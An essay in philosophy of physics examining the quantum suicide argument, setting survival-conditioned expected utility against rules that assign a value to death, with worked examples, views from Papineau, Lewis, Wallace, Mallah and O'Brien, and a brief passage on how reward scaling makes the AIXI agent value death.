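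*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends the step to the conclusion with an analogy. If a woman wonders what sort of home she could provide for a child, what she would earn if she remained childless is irrelevant. Similarly, if the agent asks what her successors will experience, only branches that contain successors are relevant. The analogy clarifies the question, but knowing what home a child would have does not by itself tell the woman whether to have one.

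### Ten units against eleven

Suppose an agent can decline an offer and have 10 units of utility for certain. If she accepts, she will have 11 units in a branch of weight 0.01 and will die in all the others. The survival-conditioned rule gives

$$V(\text{decline})=10,\qquad V(\text{accept})=\frac{0.01\times 11}{0.01}=11$$

The rule therefore tells her to accept near-certain death for one extra unit. The weight of 0.01 appears above and below the line and cancels. For any survival weight $s$ greater than zero,

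$$V(\text{accept})=\frac{s\times 11}{s}=11$$

so the advice would be the same if she survived with a weight of one in a billion. The size of the gain doesn't matter either, since 10.001 units would also beat 10. The result depends on discarding the branches where she dies, which is different from giving death a utility of zero. With death at zero, accepting would be worth only 0.11 and she would decline.

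The rule looks even stranger when compared with a gamble in which nobody dies. Suppose the agent gets 11 units in the branch of weight 0.01, as before, but 9 units in the other branches.

| Option | Result at weight 0.01 | Result at weight 0.99 | Value under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gamble with a small loss | 11 | 9 | 9.02 |
| Gamble with death | 11 | Death | 11 |

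She refuses the gamble if it would leave most of her successors one unit worse off, but accepts it if those successors would die instead. Under ordinary expected utility theory, making one result of a gamble worse can never make the gamble more attractive. It can under the survival-conditioned rule, because a bad result lowers the average only if someone is alive to experience it.

The rule also never gives her a reason to stop. Suppose the survivor receives a similar offer, with one more unit to gain, and then another. After ten such offers she has 20 units in branches with a total weight of $10^{-20}$. Under the rule she should accept every offer, because the only successors that count are better off each time.

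### Three idealisations

The example assumes that a quantum event decides who lives, that death is immediate, and that nobody in the fatal branches survives with an injury. In *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, Colin Bruce (2004) discusses similar conditions set by Tegmark.

The event must be a quantum one because premise 3 requires a branch with a survivor. If the present state of the world already determines a process's outcome, the process may end the same way in every branch, and the agent may have no successor. Bruce suggests that this condition excludes fewer processes than it seems to. Chaotic processes, such as numbered balls tumbling in a drum, amplify tiny differences so quickly that quantum events soon affect the result.

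Immediacy matters because a successor who lives for a short time still has experiences. *Expecting Immortality* argues that if a doomed branch lasts long enough for the agent to see what is coming, part of her expectation should be of seeing exactly that, and then of nothing more. Suppose that in the example the successors at weight 0.99 live for one more minute, and let $u$ be the utility of that minute. If the rule counts them as living successors, accepting is worth

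$$0.01\times 11+0.99\,u$$

which is more than 10 only if $u$ is greater than about 9.99. The agent should decline unless one frightening minute is worth almost as much to her as the whole life she would have had by declining.

Tegmark required only that death come too quickly for the observer to notice, but that may not be enough. Someone who follows Sebens and Carroll could say that during any interval between the branching and the death, however short, there are several copies of the agent, and each could be the one about to die. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* gives vacuum decay as a case with no interval. This is a hypothetical natural catastrophe in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches without warning.

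Whether vacuum decay leaves no interval between branching and death depends on how branching works. If branching spreads from an event no faster than light, it reaches an observer together with the bubble. If the whole universe branches at once, an observer five billion light-years away may spend five billion years in a doomed branch before the bubble arrives. The same paper reports that Everettians such as Carroll think there is no fact of the matter about which description is right, so the idealised case is hard to specify even in theory.

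### David Lewis's warning

The assumption that nobody survives injured is the least realistic. Something that kills the agent in most branches will usually leave her badly hurt in some of the others, and those branches may have far more weight than the ones where she escapes unhurt. David Lewis concluded that anyone who accepts the argument should mainly expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death" (quoted in the blog post *Many worlds*). His conclusion covers illness and ageing as well as accidents, since there is always some branch in which the agent has not quite died. He told enthusiasts for theories without collapse that they "should shake in [their] shoes" (quoted in *A Set-Theoretic Metaphysics for Wavefunction*, 2023).

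A small change to the example shows how much injury matters. Suppose that a branch of weight $e$, which would otherwise have been fatal, contains a successor with a terrible injury and a utility of −100. Accepting is now worth

$$V(\text{accept})=\frac{0.01\times 11-100\,e}{0.01+e}$$

If $e$ is 0.001, the value falls from 11 to about 0.9, and the agent should decline. The rule discards the branches in which the agent dies, which gives every surviving successor a larger share of the weight. The injured successor has only a thousandth of the total weight, but one-eleventh of what remains.

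Accepting is better than declining only if $e$ is less than about one in 11,000. For a general survival weight $s$, the limit is $s/110$, so when the chance of escaping unharmed is smaller, less injury is enough to make declining the better choice. An agent who cares only about her own experiences should therefore be alarmed by real dangers. If she believes the argument, she cannot expect death to end her suffering, so she has an extra reason to protect her health and stay out of danger.

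Aranyosi (2012), in *Should we fear quantum torment?*, grants for the sake of argument that such an agent should expect to live forever, but he thinks her prospects are less terrible than David Lewis feared. He argues that she should expect either to avoid serious illness or to spend nearly all of eternity unconscious, with brief moments of awareness. This makes the outlook less frightening, but accepting a gamble is still unsafe, because a dangerous act can give injured successors a large share of the surviving weight.

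Tegmark has also argued that the reasoning fails for most real deaths, because awareness usually fades gradually. The rule needs a sharp line between branches that contain a living successor and branches that do not. If consciousness comes in degrees, it is unclear at what point a successor should no longer count.

Because of these difficulties, the argument almost never applies in practice. They don't refute it in principle, because a philosopher can stipulate that death is instantaneous and that $e$ is exactly zero. Under the survival-conditioned rule, the agent then compares 11 with 10 and accepts. Anyone who thinks the agent should still decline must reject a premise or deny that the conclusion follows.

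## How a rule over observations can value death

An agent who cares only about what she will observe need not use the survival-conditioned rule. Two branches are equally good for her whenever she observes the same things in both, but this doesn't determine how good a branch is if her observations stop.

In the earlier example, the agent can have 10 units of utility for certain or accept a gamble that gives her 11 in a branch of weight 0.01 and kills her in the rest. The two options give her different weighted sets of observation histories, so the observation-centred rule also allows her to prefer either.

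### Three ways to count a death

The agent could drop the fatal branches and average over the others. She could keep the fatal branches and give them a utility of zero. Or she could keep them and give them some other utility, $d$, on the same scale that she uses for lives. The gamble is then worth

$$V(\text{accept})=0.01\times 11+0.99\,d$$

This is more than 10 only if $d$ is greater than $9.89/0.99$, or about 9.99.

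| Treatment of fatal branches | Decline | Accept | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 10 | 11 | Accept |
| Fix them at zero | 10 | 0.11 | Decline |
| Give them a value $d$ | 10 | $0.11+0.99d$ | Accept only if $d$ exceeds about 9.99 |

The second treatment is easy to confuse with the first, but an outcome with no value still belongs in the calculation. A lottery ticket that pays nothing in 99 draws out of 100 is worth much less than one that always pays. Papineau suggests that Peter Lewis may have reasoned that an outcome without experiences has no value, positive or negative, and so should drop out. Papineau adds that if this reasoning worked, it would also work in a single world, where people would have no reason to count the risk of death.

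*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* accepts this criticism and defends dropping the branches in another way. It treats the issue as a question of values, about whether oblivion belongs in a calculation of purely self-regarding utility at all. The paper argues that Wallace's proof of the Born rule cannot settle this because the proof takes a set of possible rewards as given. That seems right, but it also means that an interest in one's own observations doesn't by itself justify dropping any branches.

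### Where to put the zero

Fixing death at zero gives a sensible result in the example. If the agent survives with weight $s$, she accepts only when $11s$ is greater than 10, which means a survival weight above about 91 per cent. But the zero on a utility scale is usually arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer, so adding the same number to every outcome should leave all her choices unchanged.

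Suppose we subtract 20 from the utility of every life. Declining now has a value of −10, and the survivor of the gamble gets −9. If death stays at zero,

$$V(\text{accept})=0.01\times(-9)+0.99\times 0=-0.09$$

Since −0.09 is greater than −10, the agent now accepts. Her preferences between lives are the same, although the numbers representing them have changed. Keeping death at zero while lowering the value of every life by 20 has the same effect as keeping the original values of the lives and raising death to 20, which would make death better than any life on offer.

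Dropping the fatal branches avoids this problem. After the subtraction, the gamble is worth −9 and declining is worth −10, so the agent still accepts by the same one-unit margin.

Mallah gives a formula that shows when a shift matters. He values an option by multiplying the amount of consciousness in each branch, $m_i$, by its quality per unit, $q_i$, and adding up the results. If we add a constant $c$ to every quality, the total becomes

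$$\sum_i m_i(q_i+c)=\sum_i m_i q_i+c\sum_i m_i$$

When every option leads to the same total amount of consciousness, the last term is the same for all of them and cannot affect the choice. A fatal gamble reduces the total, so the constant matters.

Mallah thinks that people do care about the total. He suggests asking someone whether they would like to extend their life by reliving the same moments. From many discussions with defenders of quantum suicide, he concluded that they too wanted more consciousness and had confused its amount with a probability. His question also gives the zero a meaning, as the quality of life at which a person doesn't mind whether more is added. On that scale, subtracting 20 would describe a person with different preferences. But an agent who puts the zero there has already compared life with its absence, and so has chosen a value for $d$.

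The same problem occurs with AIXI, a theoretical ideal learning agent that chooses its actions to maximise expected total reward. AIXI's probabilities for what it will perceive next may add up to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, after which it perceives nothing and does nothing. The paper proves that dying has the same value as entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative, but will choose it if they are always negative. Moving the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst result into the best. Such a shift normally has no effect on behaviour, but it does here because it changes the reward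 at every step and a longer life has more steps. A designer can avoid the problem by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can, in each round, take a safe reward of 1 or try for a reward of 2 with a one-half chance of dying before it receives it. Rewards count for 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. With death worth zero, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If we instead drop the fatal outcomes and rescale the remaining probabilities in every round, taking the risk is worth 2. If we keep the fatal outcomes, leave death at zero and subtract 3 from every reward, playing safe is worth −2 and taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the agent again prefers the risk.

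### Where a value for death could come from

Giving death a value $d$ on the same scale as the lives avoids the problem, because $d$ shifts by the same amount as their values. Subtracting 20 from every outcome, including death, lowers the value of both options by 20. But $d$ cannot be a rating of what it is like to be dead, because, as David Lewis says in the remark quoted in *Expecting Immortality*, there is no such experience.

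An agent who cares only about observations can get a value for $d$ by ranking whole histories, including those that end early. Suppose that 10 and 11 are the values of her entire life under each outcome, and that the part she has already lived contributes 6. If she dies now, her life as a whole is worth 6, so accepting is worth

$$0.01\times 11+0.99\times 6=6.05$$

and she should decline. Every unit of value in this calculation comes from something she observes while alive. If she thinks that the past shouldn't count, she can subtract 6 from all three histories. Declining is then worth 4 and accepting 0.05, so her choice is the same. Wyeth and Hutter reach the formal version of this point when they extend AIXI to other utility functions. Anyone who interprets the missing probability as death has to assign utilities to histories that stop as well as to those that continue forever.

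The agent's other choices can also reveal $d$. Suppose she has a chronic condition, and her life with it would be worth 9.8. An operation would raise the value to 10 but has a 1 per cent chance of killing her. If she is indifferent about having the operation, then

$$0.99\times 10+0.01\,d=9.8$$

and $d$ is −10. The quantum gamble would then be worth about −9.8, far less than the 10 she gets by declining. A defender of the survival-conditioned rule could object that her attitude to surgery was an attitude to ordinary risk, with no guaranteed successor. If Everett is right, however, quantum events probably influence the results of most operations, so the patient has a surviving successor there too. Unless she was mistaken about what she wanted, her caution about surgery is evidence of how she values fatal branches.

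Papineau argues that death must have a lower value than survival, because if one outcome is valuable for containing the agent's future experiences, an outcome without them is worth less. Expected utility depends on relative values, so this gives her a reason to worry about dying. But it doesn't determine whether she should accept the gamble in the example. An agent with $d=9.995$ ranks death below a life worth 10, but she values the gamble at about 10.005 and accepts it. The comparison shows only that $d$ is below 10, and the choice depends on how far below.

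An agent who cares about more than her own observations has other sources. Price writes that in classical decision theory "the only 'I' who matters is the 'I' at the time of decision". He imagines a parent whose utility is the total happiness of several children, whether or not the parent lives to see it. Such a parent could set a different $d$ for each way the children's lives might go.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that AIXI's missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next. A pessimistic agent would then assume the worst possible continuation. Used as a rule for death, this would set $d$ to the utility of the worst life that could have followed. That value changes with the utility scale, as it should, but it makes dying now exactly as bad as living that life, which few people would accept. Wyeth and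 Hutter themselves say that ignorance does not inherently justify pessimism.

None of these methods requires every agent to choose the same value of $d$. Someone who sincerely sets $d$ above 9.99 will accept the gamble, and the idea that only observations matter doesn't imply that she is mistaken. The third treatment leaves her as free to choose $d$ as ordinary expected utility theory does, and it makes her decision depend on how likely she is to survive and how much she values surviving.

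### An agent at odds with her later self

Dropping the fatal branches has a cost that neither of the other treatments shares. Suppose a harmless measurement gives the agent two successors, each in a branch of weight one half. One has a life worth 0 and the other a life worth 10. Someone then offers the second successor the familiar gamble, with 11 units in one-hundredth of her branch and death in the rest. Under the survival-conditioned rule, she compares

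$$V(\text{decline})=10,\qquad V(\text{accept})=\frac{0.005\times 11}{0.005}=11$$

and accepts. The first successor gets 0 either way and doesn't mind what the second does.

Before the measurement, the agent can use the same rule to decide what she wants her second successor to do:

$$V(\text{plan to decline})=\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times 10=5$$

$$V(\text{plan to accept})=\frac{\tfrac12\times 0+0.005\times 11}{\tfrac12+0.005}=\frac{0.055}{0.505}\approx 0.11$$

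She wants the second successor to decline. This violates diachronic consistency, which requires the agent to favour a continuation that one successor prefers and the other doesn't mind. She would even give up as much as 4.8 units from both successors' lives to prevent the second from accepting, because a value of 0.2 is better than 0.11.

The conflict comes from the rescaling. If the second successor accepts, her branch's share of the surviving weight falls from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. The first successor, whose life is worth 0, then makes up almost the whole average, although nothing in her branch has changed. With a fixed value for death, the earlier agent's comparison is exactly half of the later one:

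$$\tfrac12(0.11+0.99d)-5=\tfrac12\big[(0.11+0.99d)-10\big]$$

The two sides always have the same sign, so the agent and her successor agree whatever $d$ is, including zero.

Papineau calls this kind of rescaling premature. A survivor can be certain afterwards that she survived, but he sees no reason for the agent to adopt that certainty beforehand. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that he assumes there are objective probabilities for the agent to match. In Everett's theory there are only branch weights, and the dispute is about how they should guide her. The reply is fair, but it doesn't remove the conflict, which arises even if the agent follows the survival-conditioned rule at both times.

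The philosopher Paul Tappenden defended the rescaling by arguing that an agent's expectations can differ from the branch weights when her life is at stake. Mallah objects that this would make sense only if deaths in other branches increased the amount of consciousness in the surviving ones. Events in one branch have no physical effect on another, so he sees no reason to believe in such an increase.

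One possible defense of the rule against the charge of inconsistency comes from *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, which argues that diachronic consistency has no definite meaning in these cases because most of the successors are dead and have no preferences. That may be true after a fatal event, but in this calculation the disagreement arises while both successors are still alive and have definite preferences.

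The defender could instead reject the axiom. Mandolesi concludes that Wallace's axioms are not reasonable enough to bind every rational agent. The survival-conditioned rule violates the part of diachronic consistency that requires an agent choosing within one branch to ignore what exists in the others. Someone who cares about relative phases can also violate this requirement, but without conflicting with her successors, since they may all share her wish. An agent who follows the survival-conditioned rule, however, would give something up to restrain her own successor, which is the kind of conflict Wallace's axiom was meant to prevent.

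She could also make a plan before the measurement and stick to it. The second successor would then decline because her earlier self wanted her to. This removes the conflict, but the second successor would no longer be following the survival-conditioned rule when she chooses, and her choice would depend on the first successor's life, which she will never observe. If she went back to earlier branchings, she would have to take into account countless other lives she knows nothing about.

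The most promising reply is to rescale separately at each step. Martin and colleagues describe a standard method of this kind for AIXI's predictions, which divides the probability of each next observation by the total for all possible next observations. Nobody dies in the first measurement, so each successor keeps a share of one half. The gamble then takes place within the second successor's half, and the rescaling affects only that half. The plan to accept is now worth

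$$\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times 11=5.5$$

which is more than 5, so the agent agrees with her successor.

But the value now depends on the order of events. Suppose a single measurement produces the same results at once: a life worth 0 at weight 0.5, a life worth 11 at weight 0.005, and death at weight 0.495. The agent then rescales only once, and the value is 0.11 again. Delaying the gamble by a microsecond would raise the value to 5.5, even if the final branches and their weights were identical. An agent who uses this method can agree with her successors, but she has to care a great deal about a difference in timing that may leave no trace in any of their lives.

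### What a physical theory lets an agent value

The physical theory the agent uses partly determines how much $d$ can depend on. In its barest form, the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics is a recipe for predicting observations. A physicist uses the Born rule to calculate the probability of each result, replaces the quantum state with one that matches the result she sees, and repeats the process. On this view the quantum state is a bookkeeping device for calculating the probability of each sequence of observations.

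An agent who cares only about her own observations can calculate expected utility from a theory that predicts only those observations. If she dies, the sequence of observations ends, and she can assign any value she likes to a sequence that ends. But that value cannot depend on what happens after her death, because the theory does not describe it. The widow could not use such a theory to choose between her two wills, because it does not include how much money her granddaughter will have in the bank after the widow dies.

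Many-worlds quantum mechanics describes the whole quantum state as real, so an agent's utility can depend on parts of it that she never observes. One way to express this is to represent her values by an operator $\hat U$, a mathematical object that assigns a number to every quantum state $\Psi$. She then ranks options by that number. If $\hat U$ values each branch separately, the result is the familiar sum:

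$$\langle\Psi|\hat U|\Psi\rangle=\sum_{i\ \text{alive}}|\alpha_i|^2u(o_i)+\sum_{j\ \text{dead}}|\alpha_j|^2d_j$$

Each fatal branch can now have its own value $d_j$. The widow can give a higher value to the branches where her granddaughter inherits than to those where the cousin does. The operator can also contain terms that link two branches and add an amount proportional to the cosine of the branches' relative phase, so an agent who cares about phases fits this framework too. The survival-conditioned rule does not fit, because it divides by a survival weight that differs between options.

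This freedom means the widow has to translate her values into quantum terms. She loved her granddaughter before she had heard of quantum mechanics, and that love does not specify an operator, so she has to work out which quantum states count as ones where her granddaughter is comfortably off. This is manageable for decohered branches, since each resembles an ordinary world with a recognisable granddaughter in it. But her old values may give her no guidance about states that do not divide into branches.

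## Which assumption quantum suicide refutes

Hardly anyone thinks that an agent should accept near-certain death to raise the value of her life from 10 units to 11. If an argument reaches that conclusion from premises that look acceptable, at least one premise is probably false. Three assumptions are open to doubt: that only the agent's own observations matter, that she may drop the branches where she is dead, and that many-worlds quantum mechanics is true. This kind of refutation, a reductio ad absurdum, does not show which assumption is false, so anyone who rejects the conclusion needs a separate reason for rejecting one assumption rather than another.

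### Blaming the physics

Peter Lewis thought the faulty assumption was the physics. He argued mainly against the many-minds interpretation, but Papineau notes that Lewis extended the argument to Bryce DeWitt's many-worlds theory and to the "many histories" of Murray Gell-Mann, James Hartle and W. H. Zurek. According to Lewis's argument, anyone who believes one of these theories should get into the box with Schrödinger's cat.

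But no physical theory implies a decision by itself. An agent can use Everett's theory to work out that a branch of weight 0.01 will contain a living successor and the others will not, but she still needs a rule for turning this information into a choice. The physicist David Deutsch, who defends many-worlds, regards it as an additional assumption that a decision-maker should ignore the histories in which she is absent, and he guesses that this assumption is false. Lewis later moved in this direction, writing in his 2016 book *Quantum Ontology* that the many-worlds theory, so far as it is viable, does not imply that anyone should expect to live forever.

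Papineau agrees that the theory has no such implication, but he thinks it would count against the theory if it did. He argues that our inclination to avoid death evolved, presumably because it served our ancestors' interests, so we should be suspicious of a theory on which the opposite inclination would have served them much better. But our fear of death seems weak evidence about physics. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, and in a branching world a reckless animal would leave descendants only in branches of low total weight. Fear of death would have spread through the heavier branches whether or not it served the animals' interests.

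There are more direct reasons to doubt many-worlds. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) criticises the attempts by Deutsch and Wallace to derive the Born rule from principles of rationality. The natural reason to be rational in a particular way is that it makes success more likely, but Everettians cannot give this reason before they have derived a notion of probability. If the objection succeeds, an agent in a branching universe may have no reason to use branch weights for any decision, whether or not the decision involves death. That would be a much larger problem than quantum suicide.

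Rejecting many-worlds might not be enough to avoid the conclusion. Turchin (2018), in *Forever and Again*, argues that quantum immortality is a special case of "multiverse immortality", which requires only a very large universe and a view of personal identity on which a person can survive as a copy. The universe could be large for reasons unrelated to quantum mechanics. Mallah describes an infinite classical universe in which many planets contain exact copies of the people on Earth. All the copies of one man play Russian roulette with ordinary revolvers, and slight differences between the revolvers make half of them fire, so some copies are certain to survive. How far their survival counts as his own depends on a theory of identity, but anyone who ignores the copies who die in the quantum case will be tempted to ignore them here too, so the trouble seems to come from the decision rule.

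### Papineau's two principles

In his reply to Lewis, Papineau compares two principles that an Everettian could use. Under the successors-only principle, an agent considers only how well things will go for her living successors, and weights each result by its probability. Under the all-branches principle, she also includes the branches where she has no successor, weighted in the same way.

The principles give the same advice as long as nobody dies. To see how they differ in the cat's box, suppose that coming out unharmed has a value of 0, the punishment for refusing has a value of −10, and death has a value of −1,000. If she refuses, she has a 60 per cent chance of being punished. Refusing is worth −6 under either principle. Entering is worth 0 if she counts only her living successor, but if she counts both branches it is worth

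$$\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times(-1000)=-500$$

She should therefore enter under the successors-only principle and refuse under the all-branches principle. An Everettian who follows the all-branches principle should choose as a believer in a single world would, and Papineau finds nothing in the many-minds theory that favours the successors-only principle instead. Greaves also holds that a rational Everettian should care about all her futures. A defender of the successors-only principle could still question whether a branch in which the agent dies is one of the agent's futures in the relevant sense.

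Papineau considers why Lewis might have preferred the successors-only principle. One possible reason is the view that only experiences have value, which Papineau rejects with the example of his secret garden. Even if the view were true, a future without the agent's experiences would be worth less to her than one with them.

Lewis reasoned that an agent should rescale the probabilities when some results leave her without a successor. Papineau objects that this rescales them too early. An agent's confidence should match the objective probabilities relative to her branch at the time she decides, when her probability of survival is 50 per cent. An hour later, the survivor is on a more specific branch, relative to which survival has a probability of 100 per cent. She is then right to be certain that she survived, as a lottery winner is right to be certain that she won, but she was not yet on that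 branch when she decided.

If Everett's theory contains only branch weights and no objective probabilities, Papineau cannot prove that the agent must leave the weights as they are. But Lewis would still need a reason for rescaling them, and the survivor's later certainty is not one.

Papineau also considers whether the fatal branch exists at all. A quantum state can be divided in many ways, and most of these divisions contain nothing like a recognisable world. Some philosophers have suggested that minds determine which parts count as branches. Papineau compares a future mind to a spotlight that illuminates part of reality as a definite branch. On this view, there may be no branch without a mind in it. If the agent's death would leave no branch, the all-branches principle reduces to the successors-only principle, and she has no reason to stay out of the box.

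Lewis could not rely on this, because he also directed his argument at theories in which branches do not depend on minds. Decoherence, for example, can separate a branch where the cat and the agent are both dead from one where both are alive, even if nobody is watching. Papineau adds that other people's minds could illuminate the branch where the agent dies. The box would then be dangerous again, but this would not be very reassuring, because the theory would still imply that an act likely to destroy all sentient life poses no danger.

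### What the survivor cannot make up for

David Lewis gave his own version of the argument, and Papineau's *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004) defends Everett's account of probability against him. Wallace agrees with Papineau about quantum suicide. In *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), he objects that if the argument depends only on our inability to experience oblivion, it should work equally well in a single world, where nobody experiences oblivion either. By the same reasoning, a patient awaiting a dangerous operation should not expect to die.

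Mark William O'Brien gives the fullest answer to this objection in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025, accepted by *Synthese*). He argues that the agent is certain to have experiences somewhere only if the world branches, because in a single world her experience may end. In quantum suicide, he argues, psychological continuity is unbroken, and what looks like death is "only a failure to fission", meaning that the agent continues as one person instead of splitting into two.

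The reply answers Wallace, but it changes the argument. The impossibility of experiencing death is no longer enough, and a guaranteed successor has to do the work. O'Brien's description of the case also leaves out the branch weights. Ignoring all other branching, the possibilities are:

| What happens | Living successors | Total weight with a living successor |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement | One | 1 |
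| Harmless measurement | Two | 1/2 + 1/2 |
| Deadly measurement | One | 1/2 |

If the agent did not split, her situation would match the top row. The deadly measurement also leaves one successor, but with half the weight. To treat these rows as equally good, she has to ignore a difference in weight that she would care about if the other half contained a successor in pain.

O'Brien reports that the physicist Sean Carroll, discussing the case in *Something Deeply Hidden* (2019), notes that many people find the prospect of sudden oblivion upsetting in itself, apart from the grief it would cause. The fatal branches are as real as the others and belong just as much to the agent's future, so she should not discount them. Carroll adds that one successor's gains do not compensate another for his losses. A man who has lost a dollar on an even quantum bet has little reason to be happy that someone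 in another branch has won a million, because the two are different people once they have branched. Likewise, the survivor of a quantum suicide does not compensate the versions who die.

This cannot mean that an agent should never accept a loss in one branch for a gain in another. Anyone who maximises expected utility by branch weight does that all the time, and would be right to accept Carroll's bet. The point is about what the loser can say afterwards, and if death is instantaneous, no loser is left to say anything. Carroll's better reason is the first, that people mind in advance that part of their future will be missing. It doesn't require anyone to complain later, although it describes what many people want without proving that they must want it.

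Mallah gives an account of what is missing. He calls the amount of consciousness associated with an outcome its measure and takes it to be proportional to branch weight. He distinguishes this from the outcome's effective probability, which is the measure of the people who see that outcome divided by the total measure:

$$p(\text{outcome})=\frac{m(\text{outcome})}{m(\text{all outcomes})}$$

When nobody dies, the total measure stays constant, so measure and effective probability rise and fall together and are easy to confuse. They differ in the gamble that gives the agent 11 units with weight 0.01 and otherwise kills her. If her original measure is 1, the measure of seeing 11 units is 0.01. The total measure afterwards is also 0.01, so the effective probability of seeing 11 units is 1. A survivor who knows only that she is alive can be certain she has 11 units, even though 99 per cent of the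 consciousness is gone.

Mallah defends the importance of the total amount of conscious life by changing how the bullets kill. Suppose they leave the unlucky copies to bleed to death over several minutes. The experiment was then obviously a bad idea. The survivors end up in exactly the same state as if the deaths had been instantaneous, and they have gained nothing. Mallah concludes that instantaneous deaths also make the final situation worse. A defender of quantum suicide can answer that the slow version is bad because people suffer and want to go on living, whereas instantaneous death leaves nobody with an unfulfilled wish. The comparison mainly persuades people who already care how much conscious life there will be.

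Another of Mallah's arguments is harder for the defender to answer. If the survivor in a branch of weight one half has as much consciousness as the original agent had, then by the same reasoning each of the two successors of a harmless spin measurement also has the full amount, so the measurement doubles the total. Measuring spins would then be equivalent to having babies, and Mallah suggests that failing to measure them would be criminal. Nobody thinks this, so something is wrong with giving each branch the full amount.

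The defender can avoid this problem by caring only about the average quality of experience, since a measurement cannot raise the average just by adding successors. Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, answers that people generally consider more conscious life desirable, and he likens reducing the measure to reducing the number of people. He also thinks that rationality does not constrain what an agent values. His argument therefore explains how someone who cares about her own experience can sensibly object to quantum suicide, but it doesn't show that she would be irrational not to object.

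### Value that comes from personal experience

To get round the garden example, O'Brien restricts the successors-only principle to "utility derived from personal experience". Under this narrower principle, the agent ignores the fatal branches only when she considers what the future will be like for her.

O'Brien thinks the disagreement continues because "What should I expect?" can mean two things. It can mean "What will happen?", which the Born rule answers, including in matters of life and death. Or it can mean "In which futures will I find myself?", which concerns only futures that contain a successor. Asking the second question does not imply any unusual physics. Mallah accuses believers in quantum suicide of imagining a consciousness that randomly follows one track and chooses only from tracks that continue. This criticism does not apply to O'Brien, who does not claim that anything chooses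 a track.

But an agent can ask both questions and still not know what to do. If she accepts the gamble, every successor will have 11 units, and their total weight will be 0.01. Both facts are about her own future experience, so being self-centred doesn't give her a reason to use the first and ignore the second.

O'Brien accepts that the choice between them is a matter of values. He argues that nothing objective settles it and that every way of showing the survival-conditioned rule to be irrational has a drawback. One way is to declare it a basic fact that rational agents care about all their branches. This fits badly with the outlook of Everettians such as Carroll and Wallace, who accept as little as possible beyond the quantum state. Another is to judge rules by how often the agents who follow them achieve their goals. Seen from outside, followers of the survival-conditioned rule do badly,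 since most of them soon die. O'Brien objects that this test assumes they wanted to survive in every branch, when they may have wanted only to survive somewhere.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every rational agent must reject the rule. But Papineau set out to show only that an Everettian is not obliged to enter the box. If the choice of principle is a matter of values, he is right. An Everettian who doesn't want to lose half her future can stay outside without adding an axiom of rationality, just as she needs none to prefer tea to coffee.

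Wallace's formal proof might still limit which values an agent can combine. O'Brien says that it "begins too late" to settle whether oblivion belongs among the rewards. But Wallace's framework derives rewards from the agent's preferences, so the theorist does not have to decide this for her. If she prefers certain life to certain death, the two belong to different rewards. The dominance lemma, a step in the proof, then applies to any two acts that each lead only to these rewards. She must prefer the act that gives more weight to the better reward, so she cannot treat survival with a weight of 0.01 as equal to certain survival.

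The lemma depends on diachronic consistency, which the survival-conditioned rule violates, so a defender of the rule will reject it. Another of Wallace's axioms creates a separate difficulty. Solution continuity requires that if an agent prefers one act to another, sufficiently small changes to the acts do not reverse her preference. Suppose she prefers a dull life worth 5 units to certain death. Now change the fatal act very slightly, so that she survives in a branch of weight $10^{-30}$ with a life worth 10. Under the survival-conditioned rule,

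$$V=\frac{10^{-30}\times 10}{10^{-30}}=10$$

and she prefers the almost certainly fatal act to the dull life. The same would happen with any smaller weight above zero. Wallace defends continuity on the ground that no physically possible agent can make arbitrarily precise distinctions between acts, and she would have to distinguish a weight of exactly zero from every other weight, however small.

A defender could say that the agent needs no preference about certain death because it never occurs: some tiny branch will always contain a survivor. The formula fits this reply, since it leaves the value of certain death undefined. The agent would then have no opinion about whether being dead in every branch is worse than being alive. That position is consistent, but strange for someone who says that her own future experience is what she cares about.

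### Living with vacuum decay

Because he thinks argument cannot settle the matter, O'Brien asks which attitude people could live with. He imagines that engineers discover a cheap, clean form of nuclear fusion twenty years from now, and that two decades later it supplies almost all of humanity's energy. Twenty years after that, physicists complete a fundamental theory that passes every test. The theory implies that the reactors should be creating bubbles of true vacuum at an alarming rate, so everyone should expect vacuum decay to destroy them within five minutes. Yet the reactors have been running safely for more than twenty years.

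After much debate, scientists agree that many-worlds is true and that the technology has been destroying almost all of humanity's future branches for decades. People who think that death in those branches matters are terrified at first, but they cannot stay that way in what looks like a stable utopia. They agree that the reactors must stop, but not how quickly. Some want to shut them down at once, which would lead to economic collapse, famine and war. Others want a gradual phase-out, although each hour of delay makes destruction almost certain. Nothing happens, the fear fades, and a new generation grows up believing that only surviving branches matter. People eventually regard anyone who still worries as a fanatic.

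O'Brien designed the story to remove distractions from the usual thought experiment. Nobody is left to grieve or clean up, death comes without warning, and survival has gone on too long to look like ordinary luck. If, for illustration, the weight of surviving any five minutes is one half, then after twenty years, or about 2.1 million such periods, the people still alive occupy about $10^{-633{,}000}$ of the original weight. O'Brien suggests that Carroll's attitude would not last in such a society, and that the attitude people settled into would better reflect what humans care about.

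Their fading fear is poor evidence for this. People can stop fearing a risk and still think it is serious and worth removing. Those who live beside a volcano, for example, get used to it without concluding that an eruption would be harmless. In the story, those who worry about the other branches still want the reactors stopped after the first shock has passed, and many give up only because they cannot agree on how to do it.

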